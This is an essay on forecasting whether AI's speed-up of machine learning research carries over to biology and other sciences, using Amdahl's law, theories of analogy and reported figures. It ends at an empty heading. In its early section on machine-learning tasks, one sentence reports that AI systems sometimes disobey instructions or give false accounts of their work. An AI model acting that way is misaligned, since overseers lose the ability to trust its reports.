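# From AI Research to Other Sciences: Forecasting How Far a Speed-up Carries Over

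## The inference from AI research to other sciences

Machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs by training them on data, has produced the systems that most people now call AI. Those systems have recently taken over a growing part of machine learning research, especially writing code. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Forecasters use this experience to predict how much AI will speed up biology, chemistry, materials science and medicine. They reason by analogy from a science whose experiments run on computers to sciences whose experiments may need living cells, animals or patients. The speed-up is the old duration of a piece of research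 divided by the new one.

Forecasts of how far the speed-up will carry over differ widely. Some expect most fields to move at least ten times faster. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). The biologist Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that experiments, approvals and funding set the pace of research and that AI currently improves almost none of them. Others expect large differences between fields. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that fields able to check their results by computer may pull ahead.

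### The four steps

Written out, the forecast makes four claims:

1. AI speeds up tasks in machine learning research.
2. Faster tasks speed up progress in machine learning.
3. The same AI speeds up tasks in another science.
4. Faster tasks speed up progress in that science.

The evidence from AI companies is only about machine learning. To apply it to biology, a forecaster has to assume that AI can do similar work there, and that this work matters as much to the overall pace of research.

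The claim about machine-learning tasks has the most evidence, but the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of time saved because someone still has to specify the code and check it. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes don't follow their instructions or give false accounts of their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

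Completing tasks faster does not necessarily speed up progress, even in machine learning. Chan and colleagues point out that improvements get harder to find once the easy ones are used up, experiments need computing power, some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes take a long time, chiefly the training runs of large models, which can last three months or more. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) for every human workday, and that experiments per experimenter had reached a record. But DeBardeleben (2026), a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, cautions in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that extra computing power may explain part of the rise in experiments, and that more output does not necessarily mean more scientific progress.

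Better AI also speeds up the making of better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly calibrate this feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra unit on an index of model capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, and think it has been rising.

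The inference from AI research to another science can fail because skills may not transfer. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy, and show that narrow capabilities could accelerate alone. Skills may fail to transfer partly because of how models learn. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on attempts that a computer can immediately mark right or wrong, whereas Chan and colleagues note that advances in biology might have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the split between narrow and broad is a strong simplification, and skill at easily checked tasks may eventually spill over into others. So it is an open question whether a system that debugs code well will also be good at choosing a cell line.

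Even if AI research speeds up, biology might not move much faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an organisation could run about twenty times more artificial researchers within hours or weeks by reassigning or installing computers. This would increase only the amount of thinking, and whether experiments also benefit depends on the field. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI systems superior to people in general might not speed up technology significantly, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

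AI can speed up research quickly when the work has no physical bottleneck. DeBardeleben describes a public table of the largest known networks for given limits on the number of links per node and the number of steps between any two nodes. Contributors replaced records 192 times in 2026 up to 7 October, in 80 of the table's 126 cells. The burst coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search, but because the older records have gaps, DeBardeleben does not say that AI caused it.

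### What exactly got faster

A speed-up can refer to a task, a project or a whole field, and the three figures can differ enormously. The review *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) cites an AI system that sped up one task, the analysis of data from flow cytometry, which characterises cells by passing them through a laser beam. The analysis took 5 minutes instead of 10–20, a two- to fourfold speed-up. If the cells had grown for a week beforehand, the whole experiment became perhaps ten minutes shorter.

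The same review describes a project in protein engineering, which means altering a protein until it does a desired job. With integrated AI, the project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual 6 to 12. That is a speed-up by a factor of one to two. The researchers projected that better planning could cut the time to two months, and continuous operation to a week or two.

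A field's speed-up is the increase in the combined pace of all its projects. If the laboratories that search for new antibiotics found in five years what would otherwise have taken them ten, the field's speed-up would be two. No instrument measures this speed-up directly, and it can fall well short of the speed-up of individual projects, since laboratories repeat one another's work and results may wait years for someone to confirm or use them. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, notes that two copies of a paper describing the same algorithm are worth no more than one.

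Many of the most striking figures measure throughput, the number of results per unit of time. Readers can easily mistake this for cycle time, the time from designing an experiment to getting its result. A biologist whose cells need seven days to grow can fill ten plates instead of one, which raises throughput tenfold, but each result still takes seven days. To shorten the cycle, the biologist would need something like a test that reads the cells on day three. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that an automated chemistry system handling 16 samples in parallel finished 688 experiments in 8 days, against an estimated half-day each by hand. They count this as a speed-up of about 40, but stress that such systems gain mainly from parallel and continuous operation, and that the fair comparison is with a well-equipped laboratory, not one person working on one sample at a time.

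Whether throughput or cycle time matters more depends on how much each experiment builds on the last. A screen of a thousand unrelated compounds speeds up almost in proportion to throughput. A ten-round study in which each result decides the next question takes ten cycle times, however many plates run in parallel, unless researchers use spare plates to test several possible answers in advance and skip a round.

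### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic that leads from a task to a project comes from computing, where Amdahl's law (1967) gives the gain that a program can draw from extra processors. Let f be the share of the project's time that AI speeds up, and S the speed-up of that share. Count the old duration as 1. The untouched part still takes 1 − f, the accelerated part now takes f/S, and the speed-up of the whole is

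1 / (1 − f + f/S).

If half of a project's time goes into work that AI makes 10 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its old duration, which makes it 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only double the project's speed, because the other half would take as long as before.

If AI can speed up a share f of a project's time, the ceiling on the overall speed-up is 1/(1 − f), so the share matters more than the speed. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from hardware design, in which making a stage that takes 20% of the time 20 times faster yields an overall speed-up of 1.235, against a ceiling of 1.25. Blekhman considers a literature review and hypothesis stage that takes up 5% of a project, where even a hundredfold speed-up shortens the whole by less than 5%. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address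 90% of what holds back pure mathematics and 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, which gives ceilings of about 10 and 1.4. These shares are illustrations, and the overall speed-up depends heavily on them. A tenfold speed-up of a project requires that AI can reach at least 90% of its time, and raising that share from 90% to 99% lifts the ceiling from 10 to 100.

Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an imagined three-year biomedical project with 24 months of mental work and 12 of physical work. Three of the physical months are irreducible time, a wait set by nature. If AI does the mental work 100 times faster and the laboratory stays the same, the project takes 12.2 months, a speed-up of about three. If robots also do the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, it takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, and waiting makes up 83% of that time. The three months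 of waiting are an assumption, and if they were nine, the same AI and robots would speed up the project by a factor of only about 3.8.

Amdahl's law makes assumptions that can push a forecast too high or too low. It treats the steps as strictly sequential, which real research is not. It also holds the amount of work fixed, whereas researchers with faster tools may attempt more in the same time. Computer scientists call this Gustafson's law, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents. Most important, f can change. Good reasoning may pick the one experiment that makes five others unnecessary, and DeBardeleben takes seriously the objection that capable agents should make selecting and validating ideas easier too. He replies that reasoning cannot supply some inputs, such as measurements that nobody has made.

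Money and organisation can change f as well. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It achieved this with its own animal facility, pre-approved protocols and veterinarians on standby, and only one of its six modules was AI drug design. Blekhman reads this as evidence that the speed-up came from the laboratory. The example also suggests that some delays that seem biological are caused by staffing and paperwork. Economists have built more flexible models of the same problem. Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, for example, has a separate quantity for the strength of bottlenecks, the steps whose slowness other steps cannot make up for.

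### Four kinds of experiment

Machine learning also relies on experiments. Theory seldom tells researchers whether a change to a model will help, so they train a version and test it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Trammell adds that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once but does not shorten any of them, since parts of each calculation must wait for earlier parts. Shortening them takes faster chips or some other technical advance. Throughput and cycle time therefore limit machine learning too, and any speed-up that AI companies measure already reflects those limits. Other sciences differ from it in how long an experiment takes and how sure researchers can be of the result. The entries below are rough typical values.

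| Experiment | Cycle time | Cost | Repeatability | How researchers check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning experiment | Minutes to days for small tests; months for the largest training runs | Computing power: little for small tests, vast sums for large runs | High: the same code and data can run again | Automatic score on test problems |
| Protein assay (a measurement of what a protein does) | Days to weeks, including making the protein | Materials, instruments, staff time | Moderate: small differences in handling shift the outcome | Instrument reading against a control sample |
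| Mouse study | Months; longer if the animals must breed or age | Animals, housing, trained staff | Lower: animals and laboratories vary | Comparison with untreated mice, an uncertain guide to patients |
| Clinical trial | Often years | Up to many millions of dollars | Exact repeats are rare | Outcomes in randomly assigned groups of patients, then a regulator's review |

Forecasts usually give repeatability too little attention. Codon's *AI for Science*, an essay from early 2023, reports that twenty scientists asked to move 10 microlitres of liquid will err by about 5.7%. It also describes two laboratories, in Boston and Berkeley, that needed a year to find out why identical protocols gave them different results. Robots may well reduce such errors, which would be a gain for biology with no close counterpart in machine learning. Until they do, a biologist has to repeat a surprising result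 before building on it, and each repeat adds another cycle time.

Research on animals and patients involves waits that better handling does not remove. Breeding mice to the right genotype takes many months, Blekhman writes, and some disease models give no meaningful reading until the animals are old. Ethics approval alone takes 50 to 138 days on average, according to Hebenstreit and colleagues. One researcher they surveyed had to wait three months after an intervention to look for its effect.

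Drug development involves many such waits. Tomašev and colleagues describe up to a decade of staged clinical validation after a new molecule is proposed, and cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one to market. Simulation can filter out weak candidates beforehand, but they don't regard it as a replacement for trials, because simulations are often crude approximations of the real process. They also suggest that AI could slow trials down, contrary to the usual forecast. Trials depend on a limited number of volunteers. If AI gets better at tailoring treatments to small groups of patients, it would split those volunteers into smaller pools, and recruiting enough of them for a conclusive trial could take longer than it does now.

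## How an analogy between two fields can be tested

A mouse study differs from a machine learning experiment in many ways, most of which don't affect how much AI speeds up the work. To test an inference from one field to the other, a forecaster has to know which differences matter for the conclusion. Philosophers have long studied this problem for arguments by analogy in general. More recently, computer scientists have worked out when the results of an experiment in one population can be used to calculate an effect in another.

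### What makes an analogy good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument by analogy. A source and a target are alike in some known respects, and the source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way that other planets might have inhabitants, because like Earth they orbit the Sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. These similarities give the conclusion very little support, since a planet can have all of them without having life.

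Forecasts about AI in science sometimes rest on a list of similarities between fields. For example, biologists, like machine learning researchers, read papers, write code and analyse data. Adding more similarities does little to strengthen the forecast, because some are irrelevant to the conclusion and a rule that merely counts them would support absurd arguments.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 to write the source and the target in two columns. Similarities and differences between the columns are horizontal relations, and causal links within a column are vertical ones. Hesse accepted an argument by analogy if it met three conditions. The source and target must share observable properties, which she called material analogy. A causal link in the source must connect these properties to the feature that the argument carries over. And no known difference may affect the properties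 and links that are essential to the source. For AI and a mouse study, the columns could look like this:

| | Machine learning project (source) | Mouse study (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Reading, coding, experiments, analysis | Reading, coding, experiments, analysis |
| What takes the time | Coding takes a large part | Waiting for animals takes the largest part |
| Effect of faster coding | Removes a large part of the duration | Removes a small part of the duration |

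Both fields involve the same activities, but faster coding does much less to speed up the mouse study. Hesse's last condition is meant to identify this kind of difference.

Her conditions are too strict for some good arguments. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin noted that lightning shared twelve properties with the electricity in his laboratory, and he predicted from this that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that nobody can tell whether a difference is essential without knowing the conclusion. For example, the months that mice take to age are essential to a forecast of how long a mouse study takes, but not to a forecast of how fast AI drafts the grant application.

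Paul Bartha's 2010 model starts from the conclusion, the further feature that the target is supposed to share with the source. The person making the argument must first explain how the known similarities produce that feature in the source. There must then be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to block it. In Bartha's example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. To judge the guess, a mathematician would go through the proof for rectangles, note every concept and assumption in it, and ask whether any of them is known to be missing in three dimensions.

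For AI in research, the link in the source field would be roughly that AI sped up projects because it could do certain steps well, those steps took up much of the projects' time, and no other delay took their place. Researchers can check each part of this explanation in a biology laboratory.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that general rules for analogies are possible. In his view, facts about the particular case support each inference. Galileo could infer mountains on the Moon from points of light beyond the edge of the sunlit area because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formal schema for analogies, but worries that Norton's view leaves most analogies without any useful criteria. The dispute makes little practical difference to a forecast about mouse studies, since both views require the forecaster to find out what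 takes up the time in these studies.

### Comparing mechanisms

Forecasters use AI's effect on machine learning as evidence about biology because they have seen little of its effect on biology itself. If they first had to establish that AI speeds up mouse studies by the same mechanism, they would already have the answer they wanted from the analogy. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle, as Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*.

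Steel's solution is to compare the two mechanisms at a few informative stages instead of from end to end, a method he calls comparative process tracing. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes cancer in rats, although experiments found no such effect in mice. To find out which animal is the better model for humans, researchers compared how each species breaks the poison down. Mice neutralise it very effectively in the second phase of the process, whereas rats and humans do not, so the rat was the better model. Part of the human evidence came from cells in a dish, and the comparison did not require feeding people the poison.

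The most useful stages to compare are those close to the outcome, because every earlier effect has to pass through them. In research, one such stage might be getting a usable experimental result. If biologists with AI tools plan and code faster but get usable results no earlier than before, something in between has offset the gain, and a forecaster can lower the estimated speed-up without knowing the cause.

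According to *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022), Steel's method is the same in spirit as older accounts of analogy but more detailed. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) points out an important limit. In the aflatoxin case, many people had already eaten the poison and some had liver cancer, so researchers had human data on both the cause and the suspected effect. Someone predicting the effect of a new measure has neither kind of data. For instance, health records from a region without free bed nets don't show whether people there would hang the nets over their beds or use them for fishing.

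Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, such as whether the insecticide on the nets kills the local mosquitoes, and asking people what they would do. He warns that their answers can be unreliable. A forecaster can do both for research. They can give an AI system the raw data of finished mouse studies and time the analysis, without waiting for new animals. They can also ask heads of laboratories whether they would use the time saved to run more experiments. Timing the analysis avoids the circle because it measures only one step, and the duration of the whole study still has to be predicted.

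### Recomputing an effect for another population

Steel's method mainly tests whether a cause has an effect in the target. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) provide the mathematics for calculating the size of the effect. They call an effect transportable if it can be calculated for a target population from experiments in the source population and observational data from the target. The calculation must give the same answer under every causal model that fits the stated assumptions.

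Their standard example is a treatment that researchers test in Los Angeles and want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the effect in New York is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summed over all age groups z.

In this formula, y is the outcome, do(x) means that the experimenters assigned the treatment, and the star marks New York. The formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. Suppose the treatment cures 60% of younger people and 20% of older people. In Los Angeles, where 70% of people are younger, the cure rate is 48%. If only 40% of New Yorkers are younger, the formula predicts 36% for New York.

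The formula gives wrong results if the groups do not capture what matters. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age, and that proficiency is correlated with age but has no influence on the treatment. If New Yorkers acquire their language skills earlier in life, the two cities differ in proficiency but not in age, and reweighting would change an estimate that was already right. The names of research steps could mislead forecasters in a similar way. Two fields may both have a step called "analysis", but the gain from AI depends on how easily a computer can check the result.

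The treatment can also change the weights. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a drug that works partly by changing a biological marker, such as cholesterol, that affects the disease. Because the drug shifts how common each level of the marker is, the formula has to use the frequencies among treated people in the target population. The weights of research steps could change in the same way if people who save time on coding spend it on extra experiments.

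Pearl and Bareinboim make the assumptions visible by drawing the causal links as arrows and adding a square wherever the two populations might differ. Leaving out a square means claiming that this part works the same way in both. If every variable has a square, no experimental result carries over.

Khosrowi groups the possible differences into three levels, which fit research well. Two fields can differ in how much time each step takes, in how much AI speeds up a given step, and in which steps exist and how they depend on one another. Reweighting corrects only for differences in time. For the other two levels, a forecaster needs evidence that the fields are alike, or is relying on what Khosrowi calls hope.

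### A procedure, with an invented example

Together, these ideas give a procedure for testing the analogy:

1. List the steps of a typical project in the source field and in the target field.
2. Measure how much AI speeds up each step in the source field.
3. Measure what share of a project's duration each step took up in the target field before AI.
4. Apply Amdahl's law to all the steps at once: divide each share by the speed-up of its step, add up the results and divide 1 by the sum. This is the predicted speed-up of a project in the target field.
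5. Compare the prediction with the speed-up of real projects there.

Listing the steps of research takes some care, because they differ between fields. Jones describes an economics project with US government data, which includes getting approval from the Census Bureau, gaining access to a secure data centre, writing statistical code and passing a disclosure check. Designing a cancer drug involves identifying a mutation, working out a protein's structure and testing compounds in cells, animals and people. Hebenstreit and colleagues list nine steps for biomedicine, from reviewing the literature to publication. Eight are mental work, and the other, carrying out the experiment, would contain most of a mouse study. To make a useful prediction, a forecaster would have to split that step into breeding, treatment, waiting and measurement.

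Published speed-ups for single steps vary too widely for a forecaster to just look them up. Hebenstreit and colleagues collected figures of 1.3 for consulting tasks, 1.7 for professional writing, 2.2 for coding, and 75 to 300 for writing an encyclopedia-style article. The article figure compares a machine's 8 minutes with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors say they need. Another system reportedly completed a cycle of computer-based research in 8 hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks. That is a speed-up of 150 to 300 if all 168 hours of each week are counted, but 35 to 70 with 40-hour working weeks. The speed-ups and the time shares in the procedure must count hours the same way, and the time for a step must include instructing the AI and checking its work.

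The numbers in this example are invented. Each project took 100 units of time before AI. AI makes coding 5 times faster and reading and analysis 3 times faster, but running experiments takes as long as before.

| Step | Speed-up | Machine learning, before | Machine learning, after | Mouse study, before | Mouse study, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 40 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Reading | 3 | 10 | 3.3 | 10 | 3.3 |
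| Running experiments | 1 | 30 | 30 | 65 | 65 |
| Analysis | 3 | 20 | 6.7 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Whole project | | 100 | 48 | 100 | 76 |

The machine learning project becomes about 2.1 times as fast (100/48), and the mouse study about 1.3 times as fast (100/76). The reweighted prediction for a two-year mouse study is therefore about 18 months. Applying the machine learning figure of 2.1 directly to biology would give less than a year.

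The fourth step of the procedure is easy to get wrong. Averaging the speed-ups, weighted by time, gives 3.2 for machine learning and 1.8 for the mouse study. Both figures are far too high because the slow steps dominate the total. The time shares must also be measured before a laboratory adopts AI. In a laboratory that already uses it, coding takes up very little time, so shares measured there would make the formula understate what AI has contributed.

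### How the prediction changes

The example assumes that AI is as good at analysing mouse data as at analysing machine learning experiments. Like any use of Amdahl's law, it also assumes a fixed amount of work and steps done one after another. The table gives the result for other values of some inputs.

| Change | Machine learning | Mouse study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| AI makes coding 50 times faster instead of 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
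| AI saves no time in analysing mouse data | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Researchers run a fifth more experiments, one after another | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| AI saves no time on mouse data, and researchers run a fifth more experiments | 1.9 | 0.98 |
| Better choices make a fifth of the experiments unnecessary | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Even a tenfold improvement in coding, the focus of much of the debate about AI research, hardly affects the mouse study. AI's ability to analyse mouse data matters more. If forecasters know only that AI is somewhat worse at this than at analysing machine learning results, they can still treat 1.3 as an upper limit. The aflatoxin researchers had similarly partial knowledge. According to Trott, rats had less of the poison bound to their DNA than human cells did, so the effect in rats might be a lower limit for people.

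Extra experiments can cancel the entire speed-up. The mouse study loses its advantage once the researchers add 37% more experiments one after another, while the machine learning project could add 173% more before losing its own. If the laboratory has room to run the additional animals alongside the others, the mouse study need not take longer. A study that takes slightly longer but contains a fifth more experiments may also be better. Forecasters should therefore decide in advance whether they are predicting a speed-up of the same study or a rise in throughput.

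Steel points out that some interventions change the system they act on. Trott quotes an example from Steel's book, in which an irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. But two crops required fast harvesting, so landowners rented machines instead of hiring labourers, and the wages of poorer villagers fell. A forecast based on how the village worked before would have missed this. Likewise, data on how researchers divided their time before AI may be of little use in forecasting for a laboratory that has reorganised itself around AI.

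Choosing experiments better would help the mouse study most. Dropping a fifth of them makes the study 1.6 times as fast, while making coding, reading and analysis instantaneous would make it 1.54 times as fast. A large speed-up of biology would therefore depend on a skill that the speed-up of coding in AI companies does not measure.

Steps can also overlap. If the biologist does the reading while the animals age, faster reading does not shorten the study, and the prediction falls from 1.3 to about 1.24.

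### Tests across several fields

A comparison with mouse studies alone could come out right by luck. A stricter test uses several fields, such as machine learning, computational chemistry, economics and mouse biology. Researchers would measure how much individual steps and whole projects speed up in three of the fields, then predict the project speed-up in the fourth from the share of time its projects spend on each step. They would repeat this with each field left out in turn. The predictions should be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as assuming that the left-out field speeds up by the average of the others or not at all.

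Predicting only the order in which fields speed up is easier, since the order can be right even if the estimated gains are wrong. Five fields can be ordered in 120 ways, so a correct prediction would be unlikely by chance. But the order could have other causes. Fields with a lot of coding may also be the ones whose researchers took up AI first, so it would help to compare fields in which equal shares of researchers use AI.

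Laboratories that choose to use AI may be richer or better organised than others, and so might have become faster anyway. Random assignment addresses this problem. Researchers have already run a randomised trial of AI assistance in laboratory biology, but testing the analogy requires trials in several fields, with the same tools, the same period and comparable definitions of a finished project. It would be best to randomise whole projects rather than individual researchers, because colleagues on the same project share what they have.

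Such a trial would need many more mouse studies than machine learning projects. Suppose project durations vary so much that about two thirds of them lie within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of finding a real effect, detecting a speed-up of 2.1 takes about eight projects with AI and eight without. Detecting a speed-up of 1.3 takes more than 50 of each. By the time the last mouse study finished, the AI tools would be out of date. Recording the duration of every step would at least provide early results for coding, reading and perhaps the analysis of older data.

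An easier test is to look at earlier tools, such as DNA sequencing, that also made one research step much cheaper and whose effects on their fields are on record.

For any of these tests, forecasters should register their predictions beforehand, recording the steps, the time shares, the speed-ups with their uncertainty, the definition of a finished project and the date of the comparison. Otherwise they can adjust the inputs afterwards until the prediction matches the outcome. In the example, changing only the speed-ups of coding, reading and analysis can produce any overall speed-up for the mouse study between 1 and 1.54.

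### What would refute the analogy

Suppose forecasters registered a speed-up between 1.2 and 1.4 for mouse studies, and a large trial found one between 1.0 and 1.1. The prediction would have failed, and the times for each step would help explain why. If AI had sped up coding and reading as expected but not analysis, its skill at analysis would not have transferred from AI research to mouse studies. If every step had sped up by the predicted amount but the studies still took as long as before, the list of steps would have been incomplete, perhaps because it left out a queue for space in the animal facility.

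A speed-up of three would also refute the prediction. The limit is 1.54 for a study whose experiments take as long as before, so the experiments must have become shorter or fewer. Optimists about biology would then be right, but the evidence from coding gave no reason to expect shorter or fewer experiments. A reliable speed-up of 1.3 would support the reweighted analogy and refute the simpler forecast that biology will speed up as much as machine learning.

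A single success story cannot settle whether an analogy between two fields holds. Hebenstreit and colleagues mention a company that used AI to develop a drug candidate for pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company reported going from the start of the search to a candidate for preclinical testing in 18 months, compared with at least five to six years normally, which is more than three times as fast. But the company reported the result itself, and the comparison is with other projects. We also can't tell from one case how much of the speed-up came from AI rather than from good management or an easy target.

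Companies also tend to publicise their successes, which weakens the evidence. Suppose 30 companies each try AI on one project, and each project has a one in five chance of becoming three times as fast if the analogy holds, and a one in ten chance if it fails. The chance of at least one success is then 99.9% if the analogy holds and 96% if it fails, so a forecaster learns almost nothing from hearing about one success. The number of successes among all 30 projects is more informative. The expected number is about six if the analogy holds and three if it fails, although four or five would fit both.

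## Speed-ups measured in AI research

Forecasting how much of a speed-up in machine learning will carry over to biology requires knowing how large that speed-up is. Published figures range from about 2 times, for the pace at which one company's models improve, to 52 times, for a single coding exercise. Most come from the AI companies, which choose what to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that outsiders know little about automated AI research beyond what the companies volunteer. The main alternative is scores on standard tests, but these may not reflect how laboratories use AI, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

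### Code and agents

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a tracking system can attribute more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code to Claude. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because the system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that other software generated. Its leaders' estimate of 90% or more also covers scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that nobody knows how to convert such a share into a speed-up.

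The number of lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many as in 2024. Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity, not quality. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. No engineer was going to spend that long on it, so the fixes were useful but saved far less than four years of work.

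OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday counts how long agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work, including time run by subagents that other agents launched. An agent that spends an hour on a dead end adds an hour to the total. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers. Willison (2026), a software developer, notes that OpenAI's chart climbs steeply from about $150 in July to $600 in late August, and guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. All these figures measure how much AI the researchers use, which is an input to research.

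In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, and none of the measured work reached AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Even a perfectly accurate index would show only who did the work, and a task that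 Claude leads can still take as long as before if the supervisor spends the time saved on checking the result.

### Tests on single tasks

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The figure of 52 measures the speed of the finished code, not how much sooner a research project ends. Anthropic adds that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. Comparisons between models, and between models and people, are more informative.

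A second experiment was closer to real research. Agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. Even within machine learning, the gain on this small, easily scored problem transferred only in part to models of production size.

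Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation, a skill that would help mouse studies more than faster coding would. It picked 129 moments when its researchers, working with Claude, had chosen badly and taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that the models improved, but not that their judgement is better than a good researcher's.

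OpenAI studied the tasks its researchers hand to agents, using an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to intervene at least once. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which would inflate the success rates if those tasks failed more often than the rest.

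### What developers report and what a trial found

None of the measurements above has a control group, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with the AI tools of early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for years, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to IBM's Japanese article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"), tasks with AI took 19% longer, a speed-up of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

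The slowdown applies to models that are now far out of date. The gap between belief and measurement matters more, because most of the later evidence on developers is self-reported. In a METR survey published in May 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers put their own gain at a factor of 1.4 to 2. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI at all, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was a factor of 4, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model put the gain at a factor of about 12 on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

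METR does not trust such answers much. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR calls the October answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

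### How fast the models improve

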